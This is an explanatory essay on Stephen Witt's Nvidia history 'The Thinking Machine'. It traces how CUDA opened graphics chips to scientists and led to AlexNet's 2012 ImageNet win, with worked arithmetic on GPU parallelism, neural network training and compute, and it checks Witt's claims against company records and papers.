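# Stephen Witt's history of CUDA, AlexNet and the GPU roots of deep learning

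## The book and the computing ideas behind its story

*The Thinking Machine: Jensen Huang, Nvidia, and the World's Most Coveted Microchip* is a 2025 history of Nvidia by the American journalist Stephen Witt. Three engineers founded the company in 1993 to make graphics chips for video games, and in June 2024 it became the most valuable corporation in the world. Most of that rise was due to artificial intelligence. The programs behind chatbots and image generators need enormous amounts of arithmetic, much of which runs on Nvidia's chips. Witt has to explain how a maker of game hardware came to supply AI researchers, so his book is also a popular history of modern AI.

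Jensen Huang, one of Nvidia's three founders, resigned on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026). He has been president, chief executive and a director again since Nvidia announced his reinstatement on 23 November.

### From magazine profile to book

Witt studied mathematics at the University of Chicago, worked for hedge funds for six years and graduated from Columbia's journalism school in 2011, according to the author's note in Penguin's *The Thinking Machine* (2025). His first book, *How Music Got Free* (2015), was a history of music piracy. In Modern CTO's podcast interview *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company with Stephen Witt*, he recalled an internship at Argonne National Laboratory when he was young. He had applied to the AI group, which worked on symbolic logic, but was placed in a group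 working on automatic differentiation, a technique for calculating how a program's output changes when its inputs change. He gave it up because he thought it was so far from AI. He now says he was wrong, because automatic differentiation became the standard way to train neural networks while symbolic logic went nowhere.

Witt returned to the subject because of ChatGPT. He told Modern CTO that he began writing about AI partly as a hedge, because he feared ChatGPT would put him out of work. To get access to Nvidia, he told *The New Yorker* that Huang had agreed to a profile and told Huang that the magazine wanted one, though neither was true at the time. The profile appeared in 2023, and the book grew out of it. NPR (2024) gives the profile's title as "How Jensen Huang's Nvidia Is Powering The AI Revolution". Witt says he set out to write a corporate history but ended up with a biography of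 Huang. This matters to readers interested in the history of the technology, because biographies tend to present decisions as centered on one person.

Viking published the book in the United States on 8 April 2025, according to Penguin Random House's *The Thinking Machine* (2025), and a British edition followed two days later. It won that year's Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award, which is worth £30,000, according to Shelf Awareness' *Awards* (2025).

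Four of the book's 23 chapters cover how graphics chips came to be used for neural networks. "CUDA" is named after the software Nvidia released in late 2006 to let its chips run general programs. "AlexNet" is named after the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, and "The Transformer" after the network design that Google researchers published in 2017. "Hyperscale" is the industry's word for the largest data centres. Going by the page numbers in the table of contents, which the Czech book catalogue Obálky knih reproduces, these chapters cover two decades of computing in about fifty of the 246 pages of main text. "AlexNet" closes the first of the book's two parts, which makes the 2012 contest the turning point of the narrative.

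### Witt's thesis

Witt argues that two neglected technologies rescued each other. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, had been out of favour for decades and lacked computing power. Nvidia had spent heavily on turning its graphics chips into cheap scientific computers but had no large scientific use for them. Researchers in Toronto met both needs when they trained a neural network on two gaming cards and won the 2012 contest with it. The software and the hardware "needed each other to succeed", Witt said in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, a radio interview from the week of publication. He told Modern CTO that the two were like engineers who could make an aeroplane by combining their work. One builds ever faster propellers for boats that are already fast enough, and the other keeps pushing a glider off a cliff and watching it fall.

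Witt also makes a much bolder claim. Without Nvidia, he told WNYC Studios, "we would be about 10 years behind on AI". He gave no calculation for the figure. On Modern CTO, he suggested that AI might be ten years ahead if the MIT professor Marvin Minsky had not turned away an early proposal for training neural networks. He then doubted his own suggestion and said that Huang was the one who had put the field ten years ahead. "Ten years" is best read as a way of saying "a lot". The claim that the two technologies suited each other is much easier to check, since it rests on properties of the chips and the networks.

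Nobody at Nvidia planned for neural networks, and by Witt's account the company was surprised that they ran so well on its hardware. Yet in EconTalk (2026), a long conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, Witt mostly rejected the view that Nvidia got lucky. He argued that the company was trying to unlock some new branch of science and could not have known which one. The two statements are compatible, since a firm can search on purpose and still be surprised by what it finds. But Witt's argument makes Nvidia's success depend on how long Huang was willing to keep funding the search, and the main source on that is Huang himself.

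### The evidence, and a warning about it

Most of Witt's evidence comes from interviews. He interviewed Huang six times, though the first interview was limited to an hour and meant to be the only one. To prepare, he read some 700 *New York Times* articles that mentioned Nvidia and listed every question he could find that a journalist had asked Huang, so as not to repeat any. He also spoke to two hundred people around Huang, according to *Jensen Huang biographer Stephen Witt on Nvidia founder’s ‘cult of personality’* (Hoo, 2026), and he told WNYC Studios that the interviews ran to a couple of hundred hours. The publisher lists Huang's friends, investors and employees among the sources. Witt also mentions talking to AI pioneers, who were often more worried than Huang about the technology's dangers.

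The book's great strength is that these people were present for the events they describe, but many of them also grew rich from those events. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘The rocket ship keeps going off’*, reports Witt's account of Nvidia's employees buying discounted stock that later rose about a hundredfold. Someone with that experience may well remember the lean years as a test of faith in a leader who saw further than Wall Street. These people's recollections may still be accurate, but dates, sums of money and technical claims need support from papers and company records of the time.

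Witt warned on EconTalk that Huang, his chief source, has great anecdotes, but "the details of those anecdotes tend to shift around a bit over time". For example, Roberts had heard Huang say in a talk that the estimated market for video game graphics in 1993 was zero, so nobody wanted to fund Nvidia. Witt said this was not true. After the success of games such as *Doom* and *Myst*, he said, anyone could see that PC gaming would be big money, and 30 or 40 companies were trying to build the same kind of chip, with Nvidia close to last among them.

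"Zero-billion-dollar market" is Huang's phrase for a business that has no customers yet. Huang says Nvidia looked for such markets from its first day, but Witt thinks he came to the idea only after the early years and then projected it back onto 1993. In Witt's account, Nvidia began in a brutally crowded market, survived partly by hiring away its rivals' best engineers, and came out determined never to compete that way again. On this reading, CUDA was as much a way to escape competition as a vision of science. Witt gives different counts of the rivals during the conversation, first "30 or 40", then "40 plus", then "29, 30, 40", so the figure sounds like an estimate from memory.

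Witt's spoken remarks need the same care as Huang's. On Modern CTO he said CUDA stood for "Compute Unified Domain Architecture", but in Nvidia's name the "D" stands for "Device". In the same conversation he first said Nvidia went public in 2001 and later said it was in the nineties; it went public in January 1999. Such slips are normal in speech, but they are a reason to prefer the book where the two differ. The book also overstates some things. Witt writes that Huang "never offered a single political opinion", and *Book review*, a reader's assessment on the forum LessWrong, counters that Huang has voiced opinions on immigration policy and export restrictions.

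### Two kinds of chip

A central processing unit, or CPU, is the main general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer. It runs a few streams of instructions very fast. This suits most everyday software, in which each step depends on the one before. A spreadsheet, for example, has to work out the entries in a column before it can add them up.

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at the same time. Game designers needed such a chip because a game stores objects as points in space and, whenever the player turns, must recalculate where each point falls on the screen and then the colour of every pixel. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 has about two million pixels, so showing sixty pictures a second means calculating more than 120 million pixel colours a second. The colour of one pixel hardly ever depends on the colour of its neighbour, so a chip with hundreds of slower units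 can divide the work and finish far sooner than one very fast unit that calculates the pixels one at a time.

Parallel computing means splitting a calculation into parts and working on them at the same time. Witt likes to explain it using the clock cycle, the regular pulse that drives a chip. On EconTalk he said that about 3% of the silicon in a classic Intel CPU is active at each pulse, compared with 30 or 40% in an Nvidia chip. He gave no source for these percentages, but he is right that the Nvidia figure should be higher. A CPU uses much of its area for fast memory and for circuits that predict the next instruction, so that its few streams of instructions don't have to wait. A GPU uses more of its area for arithmetic.

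Not all chips are built like GPUs because software is hard to write for them. Programmers have to find parts of a problem that do not depend on one another, and whatever they cannot split limits the speedup, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, and 95% of its work divides perfectly among 1,000 units while the remaining 5% has to run in sequence. The parallel part shrinks from 95 seconds to about a tenth of a second, but the other 5 seconds stay, so the program runs just under 20 times faster on 1,000 times as many units. A GPU is therefore worth using only when almost all of a problem is parallel, and for years few people outside graphics had such a problem and were willing to rewrite their programs for it.

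### Neural networks, training and compute

A neural network is such a problem. It is a program made of layers of weighted sums. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, which in the first layer might be the brightness of the pixels in a photograph, and turns it into another list for the next layer. To get one output, the program multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative totals with zero:

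output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, b is a constant, f is the simple function and the w's are the weights, which nobody sets by hand. The last layer's outputs are the answer, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog".

A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, because each output has its own weight for every input. Processing one image therefore takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. The 1,000 sums, one for each output, use the same inputs and don't depend on one another, so a computer can calculate them at the same time. A hypothetical CPU that does a billion multiply-and-add steps a second, one after another, would finish the layer in a thousandth of a second. A hypothetical GPU with 1,000 units, each only half as fast, would calculate one sum on each unit and finish in two millionths of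 a second, 500 times sooner. Real chips fall short of this, mainly because they have to move the million weights from memory to the units. Programmers reduce this delay by processing images in batches, so that each weight is used many times once it has arrived.

GPUs also suit neural networks because games use the same arithmetic. Rotating a point in a three-dimensional scene means multiplying its coordinates by a set of numbers and adding the results.

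Training adjusts the network's weights over many examples to reduce its errors. The program runs an image through the network, compares the scores with the correct label and computes a single number for the error. It then works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. This procedure is called backpropagation, and it is a special case of automatic differentiation, which Witt encountered at Argonne. Finally, the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If raising a weight of 0.50 would increase the error at a rate of 2, and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The program then repeats the process with the next batch of images. The rounds must run in sequence because each starts from the weights the previous one produced, but nearly all the work within a round can be done in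 parallel.

The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Together, the two passes through the layer above require about three million multiplications per training image, or six million operations with the additions. Fifty passes through a collection of a million images then require 300 trillion operations, or 3 × 10¹⁴. AI researchers use the word "compute" for this total, the number of arithmetic operations performed for a model. A faster chip does the same number of operations in less time. The imaginary CPU would need about 42 hours for this one layer, and the imaginary GPU about five minutes.

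A useful network has many layers, and its designers may have to train it dozens of times before they find a version that works. With the slower machine, they would never try most of those versions. But before CUDA, not everyone could use the speed of graphics chips, because a scientist who wanted to compute a weighted sum on one had to express it as a drawing task.

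## 1999 to 2011: how CUDA opened graphics chips to scientists

Nvidia introduced its GeForce graphics cards in 1999. In its *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010), an annual report to the US stock market regulator, the company told investors that it had invented the GPU in 1999. But Witt writes that Nvidia's marketing team made up the term "graphics-processing unit" and got hardware reviewers to adopt it. "We invented the category so we could be the leader in it," said Vivoli, who led the campaign.

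### Computing by drawing

Over the next few years game designers began to write their own small programs, called shaders, for these chips. A shader runs once for every pixel and calculates its colour. Ian Buck, then in a small graphics group at Stanford, was following this development in 2000. He recalls in Nvidia's *Inside the Programming Evolution of GPU Computing* that shaders then had four instructions, maybe eight. According to Witt's *New Yorker* profile, Buck joined 32 GeForce cards together to play the game *Quake*, then used shaders to access the cards' arithmetic circuits.

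Scientists used graphics chips for calculations by storing their data as images. To add two lists of a million numbers, for example, a scientist stored each list as an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with her numbers in place of the colours. She then told the chip to draw a third image of the same size, using a shader that looked up one value from each of the first two and added them. The finished image contained the sums, which her program read back as numbers.

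This worked well for adding one list to another but badly for much else. A shader could write only to its own pixel and could not pass a result to its neighbour, so even summing a single list meant drawing a series of ever smaller images. Scientists also had to learn graphics programming first. Buck's doctoral work at Stanford, which he finished in 2004, included Brook, a programming language that hid the drawing from users but did not remove the hardware's limits. Real-Time Rendering, a website on graphics programming, reports that a speaker called this period "GPU computing 1.0" and described its method as the "use (or abuse)" of graphics tools.

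Witt told EconTalk that quantum physicists and medical imaging researchers were hacking Nvidia's cards in this way, and that Huang decided to build them a proper platform. Buck joined Nvidia and ran the platform's software side.

### Why processors stopped getting faster

The other central figure in Witt's account is John Nickolls, an engineer who had co-founded the parallel computer maker MasPar. In early 2003 he wrote Huang an unsolicited letter to warn that a rule called Dennard scaling would fail around 2005, and that shrinking transistors would then stop making processors faster.

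The rule takes its name from Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V is the voltage and f is how many times a second it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size. Capacitance falls to 0.7. They can also cut the voltage to 0.7 and run the transistor about 1.4 times faster. Power per transistor then falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, each of them faster, and the chip runs no hotter than before. For decades this gave programmers faster computers without any effort on their part.

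It ended because voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are switched off. If the voltage stays where it is while everything else shrinks and speeds up as before, each transistor uses as much power as its predecessor. There are twice as many of them, so the heat doubles.

Engineers responded by holding the clock speed roughly steady. They still got twice as many transistors with each generation, and the obvious use for them was more processors. Slower processors are also more energy-efficient because they can run at a lower voltage. If halving the speed lets the voltage drop to 80%, each processor uses 0.8² × 0.5, or 32%, of the original power. Two of them can then do the same work as the fast one for 64% of the power, if the work can be split between them. Graphics work can be split almost perfectly, so GPU makers could keep adding processors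 long after CPU makers had run out of easy gains.

In August 2008 Nickolls told a chip conference that individual processors were no longer getting faster, which was common knowledge by then. His slides, *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (2008), list 2, 4 or 8 processors on a CPU and up to 240 on a GPU. The evidence that he foresaw the end of faster individual processors in 2003 is Witt's account of the letter. In its *2011 Annual Review* (2011), Nvidia told shareholders that it had foreseen the importance of energy efficiency "half a decade ago", which would be about 2006.

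### Threads, blocks and shared memory

Nvidia introduced CUDA in November 2006, along with a new chip design. The article *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) dates the software's release to 2007, so histories give both years. Buck told The Next Platform that the goal was for anyone who knew C, C++ or Fortran and understood threading to be able to program a GPU without great difficulty.

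A CUDA programmer writes an ordinary function that does the work for one piece of the data. The chip then runs thousands of copies of it, and each running copy is a thread. Threads come in groups, or blocks, of up to 512. To add lists a and b, each a million numbers long, and put the results in list c, a programmer might choose 256 threads per block. Every thread runs the same two lines:

i = block number × 256 + thread number

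if i is less than 1,000,000, then c[i] = a[i] + b[i]

The first line gives each thread its own position in the lists. Thread 10 of block 2, for example, works on position 522. A million divided by 256 is 3,906.25, so the programmer needs 3,907 blocks. The first 3,906 blocks cover 999,936 numbers, and the last uses 64 threads for the rest. Its other 192 threads fail the test in the second line and do nothing. The code involves no images or colours and looks much like the loop a programmer would write for a CPU.

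Blocks let the same program run on chips of different sizes. Nickolls and colleagues describe a GPU with 14 multiprocessors, each of which has eight cores and can hold 768 threads, or three of these blocks. The GPU can work on 42 blocks at once and starts a new one whenever one finishes, so the program takes about 93 rounds. A cheap chip with a single multiprocessor would need about 1,300 rounds to run the same code. CUDA requires that blocks not depend on one another, so the chip can run them in any order.

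Holding 768 threads on eight cores lets the cores work on some threads while others wait for data. Fetching a number from the card's main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles. The hardware handles threads in groups of 32 that share each instruction. If half of a group takes one branch of a program and half takes the other, the chip runs the two branches one after the other, which slows the program.

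Threads within a block can also cooperate, because each multiprocessor has 16 kilobytes of fast memory that they can all read and write. This shared memory speeds up matrix multiplication considerably, which is the calculation that a neural network layer performs on a batch of images. It doesn't help with adding lists, since each number is used only once.

Take two tables of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. Each entry in their product combines a row of the first table with a column of the second, which means reading 2,048 numbers. There are about a million entries, so a simple program makes about 2.1 billion reads from slow memory, and most of them fetch numbers that other threads have already fetched. A better program gives each block of 256 threads a 16-by-16 patch of the answer:

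1. Each thread copies one number from each table into shared memory, so the block now holds two 16-by-16 tiles.
2. The threads wait at a barrier until all of them have finished copying.
3. Each thread multiplies and adds 16 pairs of numbers from the tiles and keeps a running total.
4. The threads wait again, then load the next two tiles. After 64 rounds the patch is complete.

The block uses each number 16 times after fetching it, so reads from slow memory fall to about 134 million. The gain depends on how often a program can reuse its data. When Nickolls and colleagues used shared memory to multiply a table of mostly zeros by a single list, their program ran only about 20% faster.

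CUDA also had limits. Blocks could not send each other messages directly, and a function could not call itself. Data had to travel from the computer's memory to the card and back, so a GPU is a poor choice for adding two lists unless they are already on the card. If each list has a million numbers, the computer has to move two million numbers to the card and one million back to avoid doing a million additions.

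For heavier calculations the gains were large. Nickolls and colleagues report that CUDA programs reconstructed MRI scans 263 times faster than a CPU, simulated molecules 10 to 100 times faster, and simulated the motion of stars and other bodies 50 to 250 times faster. Three of the four authors worked for Nvidia, and the comparisons are with CPU programs that ran one step at a time. A well-tuned program using all of a CPU's cores would have narrowed the gap. But even a fivefold speedup, a tenth of the smallest astronomy gain, would have been worth having on a card that cost a few hundred dollars.

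### A market without customers

Witt traces Nvidia's decision to build all this to copying in the chip industry. Companies routinely studied each other's hardware, and hobbyists dissolved Nvidia's chips in boiling sulphuric acid to photograph the circuits, so a better graphics chip gave Nvidia only a short lead. Huang wanted a product so commercially unattractive that his main rival, ATI, would not copy it. A cheap scientific supercomputer fitted because it had no obvious buyers. As an example of this "zero-billion-dollar market", Witt told EconTalk about an early medical imaging machine that cost a couple of million dollars to build and had two customers.

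The circuits that ran CUDA were on the same chips that Nvidia sold for games, so millions of players covered the cost of developing a product that a few thousand scientists wanted. Brett Coon, one of the first CUDA engineers, told Witt that the "genius" of CUDA lay in making gamers cover this huge cost. Earlier makers of parallel computers had no such income, and Huang told Witt that their success rate had been "literally zero".

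Nvidia expected to earn its return on CUDA through lock-in. CUDA was free to download but ran only on Nvidia's chips, so a laboratory that had spent years writing CUDA code would have to rewrite it to use another company's. "It's vendor lock. There is no out," an Nvidia employee named Aarts says in the Penguin Random House book. The need to rewrite code also worked against Nvidia at first. Weather forecasters had a million lines of code for ordinary computers and did not want to spend years converting it, Witt told EconTalk.

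CUDA tied users to Nvidia less than Aarts suggests, at least in the early years. Nvidia's cards also ran OpenCL, a rival system that works on chips from several makers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* with Buck, OpenCL users gained that freedom but lost automated tools such as memory management. Researchers at the University of Illinois built a prototype that converted CUDA programs to run on ordinary CPUs. The idea of threads and blocks could therefore work on other chips, and users stayed with Nvidia because of convenience and the growing stock of code that other people had already written.

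### Costs and doubts

Witt describes a decade in which investors punished Huang for this project. He writes in his profile that Nvidia's shares had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, and he told Lichtenberg that the price "went down, or was stagnant, for 10 years". Readers can check both statements against Nvidia's annual report. The research figures below are calculated from Nvidia's reported percentages of revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products.

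| Year ending in January | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.10 billion | $3.42 billion | $3.33 billion |
| Research and development | $0.69 billion | $0.86 billion | $0.91 billion |
| Gross margin | 45.6% | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Change in Nvidia's share price | +19% | −69% | +100% |
| Change in S&P chip company index | −7% | −40% | +57% |

The 70% figure is right, but CUDA explains at most a small part of the fall. The shares rose in the first full year after CUDA's launch. In the next year, a recession cut the share prices of chip companies in general by 40%. Nvidia's sales of desktop graphics chips also fell by 29%, and the company set aside $196 million to deal with faulty notebook chips. After insurance payments, that charge accounts for about half of the fall in gross margin. CUDA's extra circuits may have made the chips more expensive to produce, but Nvidia did not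 report their cost separately.

Nvidia's shares were worth less in January 2010 than in January 2002, but "stagnant" describes them only if one compares selected dates such as these. In between, they fell by more than 80% in a single year and then rose sevenfold by January 2008.

Witt's figure for CUDA's cost is too high for these years. He told EconTalk that Huang was spending "a billion dollars plus" a year in research money on it. Nvidia's entire research budget, which also paid for game graphics and mobile chips, was below a billion dollars in all three years. Witt's total of $10 billion could be right only if it covers a much longer period.

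Estimates of CUDA's popularity differ even more. The profile says that downloads peaked in 2009, and Witt told EconTalk that there were perhaps a hundred thousand a year. The Claremont Review of Books, in a review of Witt's book and another on Nvidia, says that "only a few hundred people" downloaded it annually. The lower figure cannot be right, because Nickolls and colleagues counted tens of thousands of CUDA developers by early 2008, and Nvidia said in 2010 that over 300 universities were teaching it. These are the company's own numbers, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred for the lower figure to be correct.

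CUDA had modest success with rich institutions before its greater success with poorly funded researchers. By 2010 Nvidia's customers included Chevron and General Electric's health care business, and its chips powered China's Tianhe-1A, which Nvidia described in 2011 as the world's fastest supercomputer. Witt argues that well-funded scientists could get time on a real supercomputer, which left CUDA to the "mad scientist" with no money. That describes the neural network researchers who took up CUDA around 2009, but not these larger customers.

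### Why Intel did not follow

Intel was far larger than Nvidia and could easily have afforded a project like CUDA. Witt gives two explanations for why Intel fell behind, and they do not quite agree. In the book, Intel fails to see the problem. Bryan Catanzaro, later an important figure at Nvidia, was an intern at Intel in 2001 and had to design a chip that would run at ten billion cycles a second. He calculated that this was impossible, but his supervisor told him he must have made a mistake, because the chip was on Intel's road map.

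On EconTalk, Witt said that many people at Intel saw what was coming, and that the company had its own parallel graphics project in the mid-2000s. Pursuing it would have meant lower profit margins, which Intel's shareholders would not accept. Witt added that the people telling him this might be covering for themselves. Their explanation fits Clayton Christensen's argument in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, which Huang assigned to his executives, that successful firms ignore small, unprofitable markets for sensible reasons and newcomers use those markets to grow.

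Both explanations could be true of different years, since a road map from 2001 is weak evidence of what Intel's managers believed in 2006. But the second leaves out Intel's engineering problems. Intel did spend heavily on its graphics project, Larrabee, and when it cancelled the consumer version in December 2009, it said the chip and its software were behind schedule. Shareholder pressure also cannot fully explain the difference between the companies, because Nvidia had impatient shareholders too. Nvidia had less to lose, however, because moving calculations from CPUs to GPUs helped its business and threatened Intel's main one.

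### Luck or foresight

Witt argues that Nvidia did not simply get lucky, because it was deliberately searching for a breakthrough. Documents from the time support his account of the search. Nickolls and colleagues list chemistry, physics, sorting and searching among CUDA's early uses, and Nvidia's 2010 report adds drug research, oil exploration and financial risk. Neither list includes neural networks. Witt says that computer vision, where neural networks would later succeed, was "way down at the bottom" of Nvidia's list of possible applications.

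Discussing Nvidia's early years on EconTalk, Roberts raised the problem of survivorship bias. Many founders bet on markets that nobody else believed in, and we hear mainly from those who won. Witt replied that Nvidia's survival was no accident, asking "who gets to be the survivor?" and pointing to its poaching of engineers. This is a fair answer for the 1990s, when Nvidia faced known competitors, but it does not apply to CUDA, because ruthless hiring could not create a new science.

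In its 2011 review, Nvidia presented two initiatives from about five years earlier, parallel processors and mobile processors, and said the beliefs behind both had turned out to be "well placed". The same leader had made both bets with similar confidence. Nvidia later gave up on chips for mobile phones, while its bet on parallel processors made it the most valuable company in the world.

Huang can claim credit for keeping the bet on parallel computing cheap enough to sustain, with gamers' money, until someone found a use for it. *Book review* quotes him describing Nvidia's success as "luck, founded by vision", which gives luck more credit than his biographer does.

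## 2009 to 2012: neural networks on graphics cards and the AlexNet result

CUDA found its major use in Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. Hinton had studied neural networks since the 1970s and helped popularise backpropagation in 1986. In 2009 his group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. He told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then wrote to Nvidia asking for a free one. "They said no," he told Witt. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* also includes this passage from Witt's profile. In the Penguin Random House book, Witt adds that Hinton sometimes could not get the CUDA group to answer his emails. The story fits Witt's view that nobody at Nvidia planned for neural networks, but it rests on Hinton's memory.

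Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students, believed neural networks would keep improving with more data. In 2011 he persuaded Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students, to train one on ImageNet, a new collection of millions of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, a CUDA program for training image networks on a single card, and he extended it to use two. Witt writes that Krizhevsky ran the two GeForce cards in his bedroom. Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum, confirms this in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* and adds that the bedroom was in Krizhevsky's parents' house. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it.

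### Earlier networks on graphics cards

Kumar Chellapilla and two colleagues trained a neural network on a graphics card in 2006, before Krizhevsky did and before CUDA came out. Their network ran about four times faster than it did on a CPU.

At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used CUDA for much larger networks in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Published deep belief networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and the Stanford group wanted to train one with 100 million. Transfers between the computer and the card were slow, so they kept all the weights on the card during training and sent the images over in large batches.

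The graphics card was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU, with the largest gains on the largest networks. It processed a million examples for a network of 45 million weights in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. The card was only about ten times faster for networks that connected each unit to a small patch of the image, because these required many small matrix multiplications instead of a few big ones. It trained a four-layer network with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks.

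In Switzerland, Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained a plain network of about 12 million weights on a GPU to read handwritten digits. It misread 0.35% of the test digits, according to the dataset list *databases for AI*. Their next network, DanNet, was the same type as AlexNet and ran about 60 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. Hsu credits it with winning four image recognition contests in 2011. The contests used fairly small image collections, and he writes that the results did not change computer vision.

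### How AlexNet worked

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue and epilogue. The network takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a score to each of 1,000 categories, such as "leopard" or "cherry". It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input.

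A convolutional layer uses small grids of weights called filters. The program places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results. It then slides the filter along and repeats this with the same weights. The total is high wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights per filter. Each filter moves four pixels at a time, which gives 55 positions across and 55 down.

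This greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer turns 150,528 input numbers into 290,400 outputs, which would take about 44 billion weights if the layer were fully connected but takes about 35,000 with convolution. The design also builds in the sensible assumption that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph. Filters in the later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges and colours and eventually to parts of objects. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton, developed networks of this kind for reading handwriting around 1990. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998.

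Krizhevsky's two Nvidia GTX 580s had only 3 gigabytes of memory each, and the network he wanted did not fit on one, so he put half of the filters on each card. To limit the traffic between the cards, he had them exchange results only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer, for example, use outputs from both cards, while those in the fourth use only outputs from their own card. The larger network cut the error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-card version that had half as many filters in most layers. In every run, the split also led the first-layer filters on one card to respond mostly to colour, while those on the other mostly ignored it.

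The team also relied on methods that owed nothing to Nvidia. One was the rectified linear unit, the function that replaces negative totals with zero:

f(x) = max(0, x)

Most earlier networks used a function such as tanh, whose curve flattens for large totals. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the function's slope at each layer. For a total of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so almost none of the signal gets through and the weights below hardly change. The slope of the rectified unit is 1 for every positive total. In a test on a smaller collection of images, a network with rectified units reached the same training error as a tanh network in a sixth of the passes.

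The other problem was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images instead of learning patterns that also apply to new ones. Dropout, a method from Hinton's group, reduces overfitting by randomly setting each output in two of the fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. The random choice is made again for every training image, so no unit can depend on another particular unit being present. Training with dropout takes about twice as many steps. Krizhevsky also trained on random 224-by-224 patches of 256-by-256 images and on their mirror images. The CPU prepared these while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so they added no training time.

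### How much calculation it took

The paper gives enough detail for an estimate of the total compute. The five convolutional layers have only about 2.3 million weights but need about 666 million multiplications per image, because each filter works at many positions. The three fully connected layers have about 59 million weights and use each one once. Together that makes about 725 million multiplications, or 1.45 billion operations with the additions. The backward pass roughly triples this. Krizhevsky ran 90 passes through 1.2 million images:

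1.45 billion × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

Each GTX 580 could in theory do 1.58 trillion operations a second, so two cards at full speed would have trained AlexNet in about 41 hours. They took five to six days, which puts them at roughly 30% of their peak. That is respectable for hand-written code. Convolution helped because it reuses most filter weights hundreds of times per image.

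The program adjusted the weights after every 128 images, or about 840,000 times in all. Each adjustment took a little over half a second.

### The 2012 contest

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, began the ImageNet collection at Princeton in 2007 and moved to Stanford in 2009. She wanted pictures of every kind of object people commonly encounter. According to Understanding AI, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates hired to label the pictures would need more than 18 years. They instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Li then started a yearly contest using 1,000 of the categories. The winners in 2010 and 2011 improved only slightly on existing methods, and she began to wonder whether the collection was too difficult for the algorithms of the time.

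Krizhevsky's team entered the 2012 contest as SuperVision. The contest measured top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The figures below come from the organisers' results, ImageNet (2012), and from the paper.

| Program | Networks averaged | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training images | 7 | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, with the contest's images only | 5 | 16.4% |
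| A single AlexNet | 1 | 18.2% |
| Runner-up, from the University of Tokyo | none | 26.2% |

The 15.3% that histories usually quote came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a further release of ImageNet with 15 million images. For the single network that trained in under six days on two cards, the best figure is 18.2%. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured it on a separate set of validation images, where their results were within 0.1 points of the official test. The runner-up also combined several classifiers, so the averaging was not an unfair advantage, and one AlexNet alone would still have won by eight points.

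Witt says that AlexNet was the only neural network in the contest, and the organisers' records support him. Six teams submitted 16 entries for classifying images. The other five teams all started from features that people had designed, such as descriptions of the edges and colours in small patches of a picture. They then used simpler methods to sort the images by these features. At the time, Li thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact".

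The book is less reliable on the contest's decline. Witt gives 35 entrants in 2010, 15 in 2011 and seven in 2012. But Understanding AI counts 11 teams in 2010, so Witt's 35 is probably the number of entries, and one team could submit several. The seven in 2012 were teams, including one that entered only a side contest on recognising dog breeds. The number of teams therefore probably fell from 11 to seven, a much smaller decline than Witt's figures suggest.

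### The hundredfold speed-up

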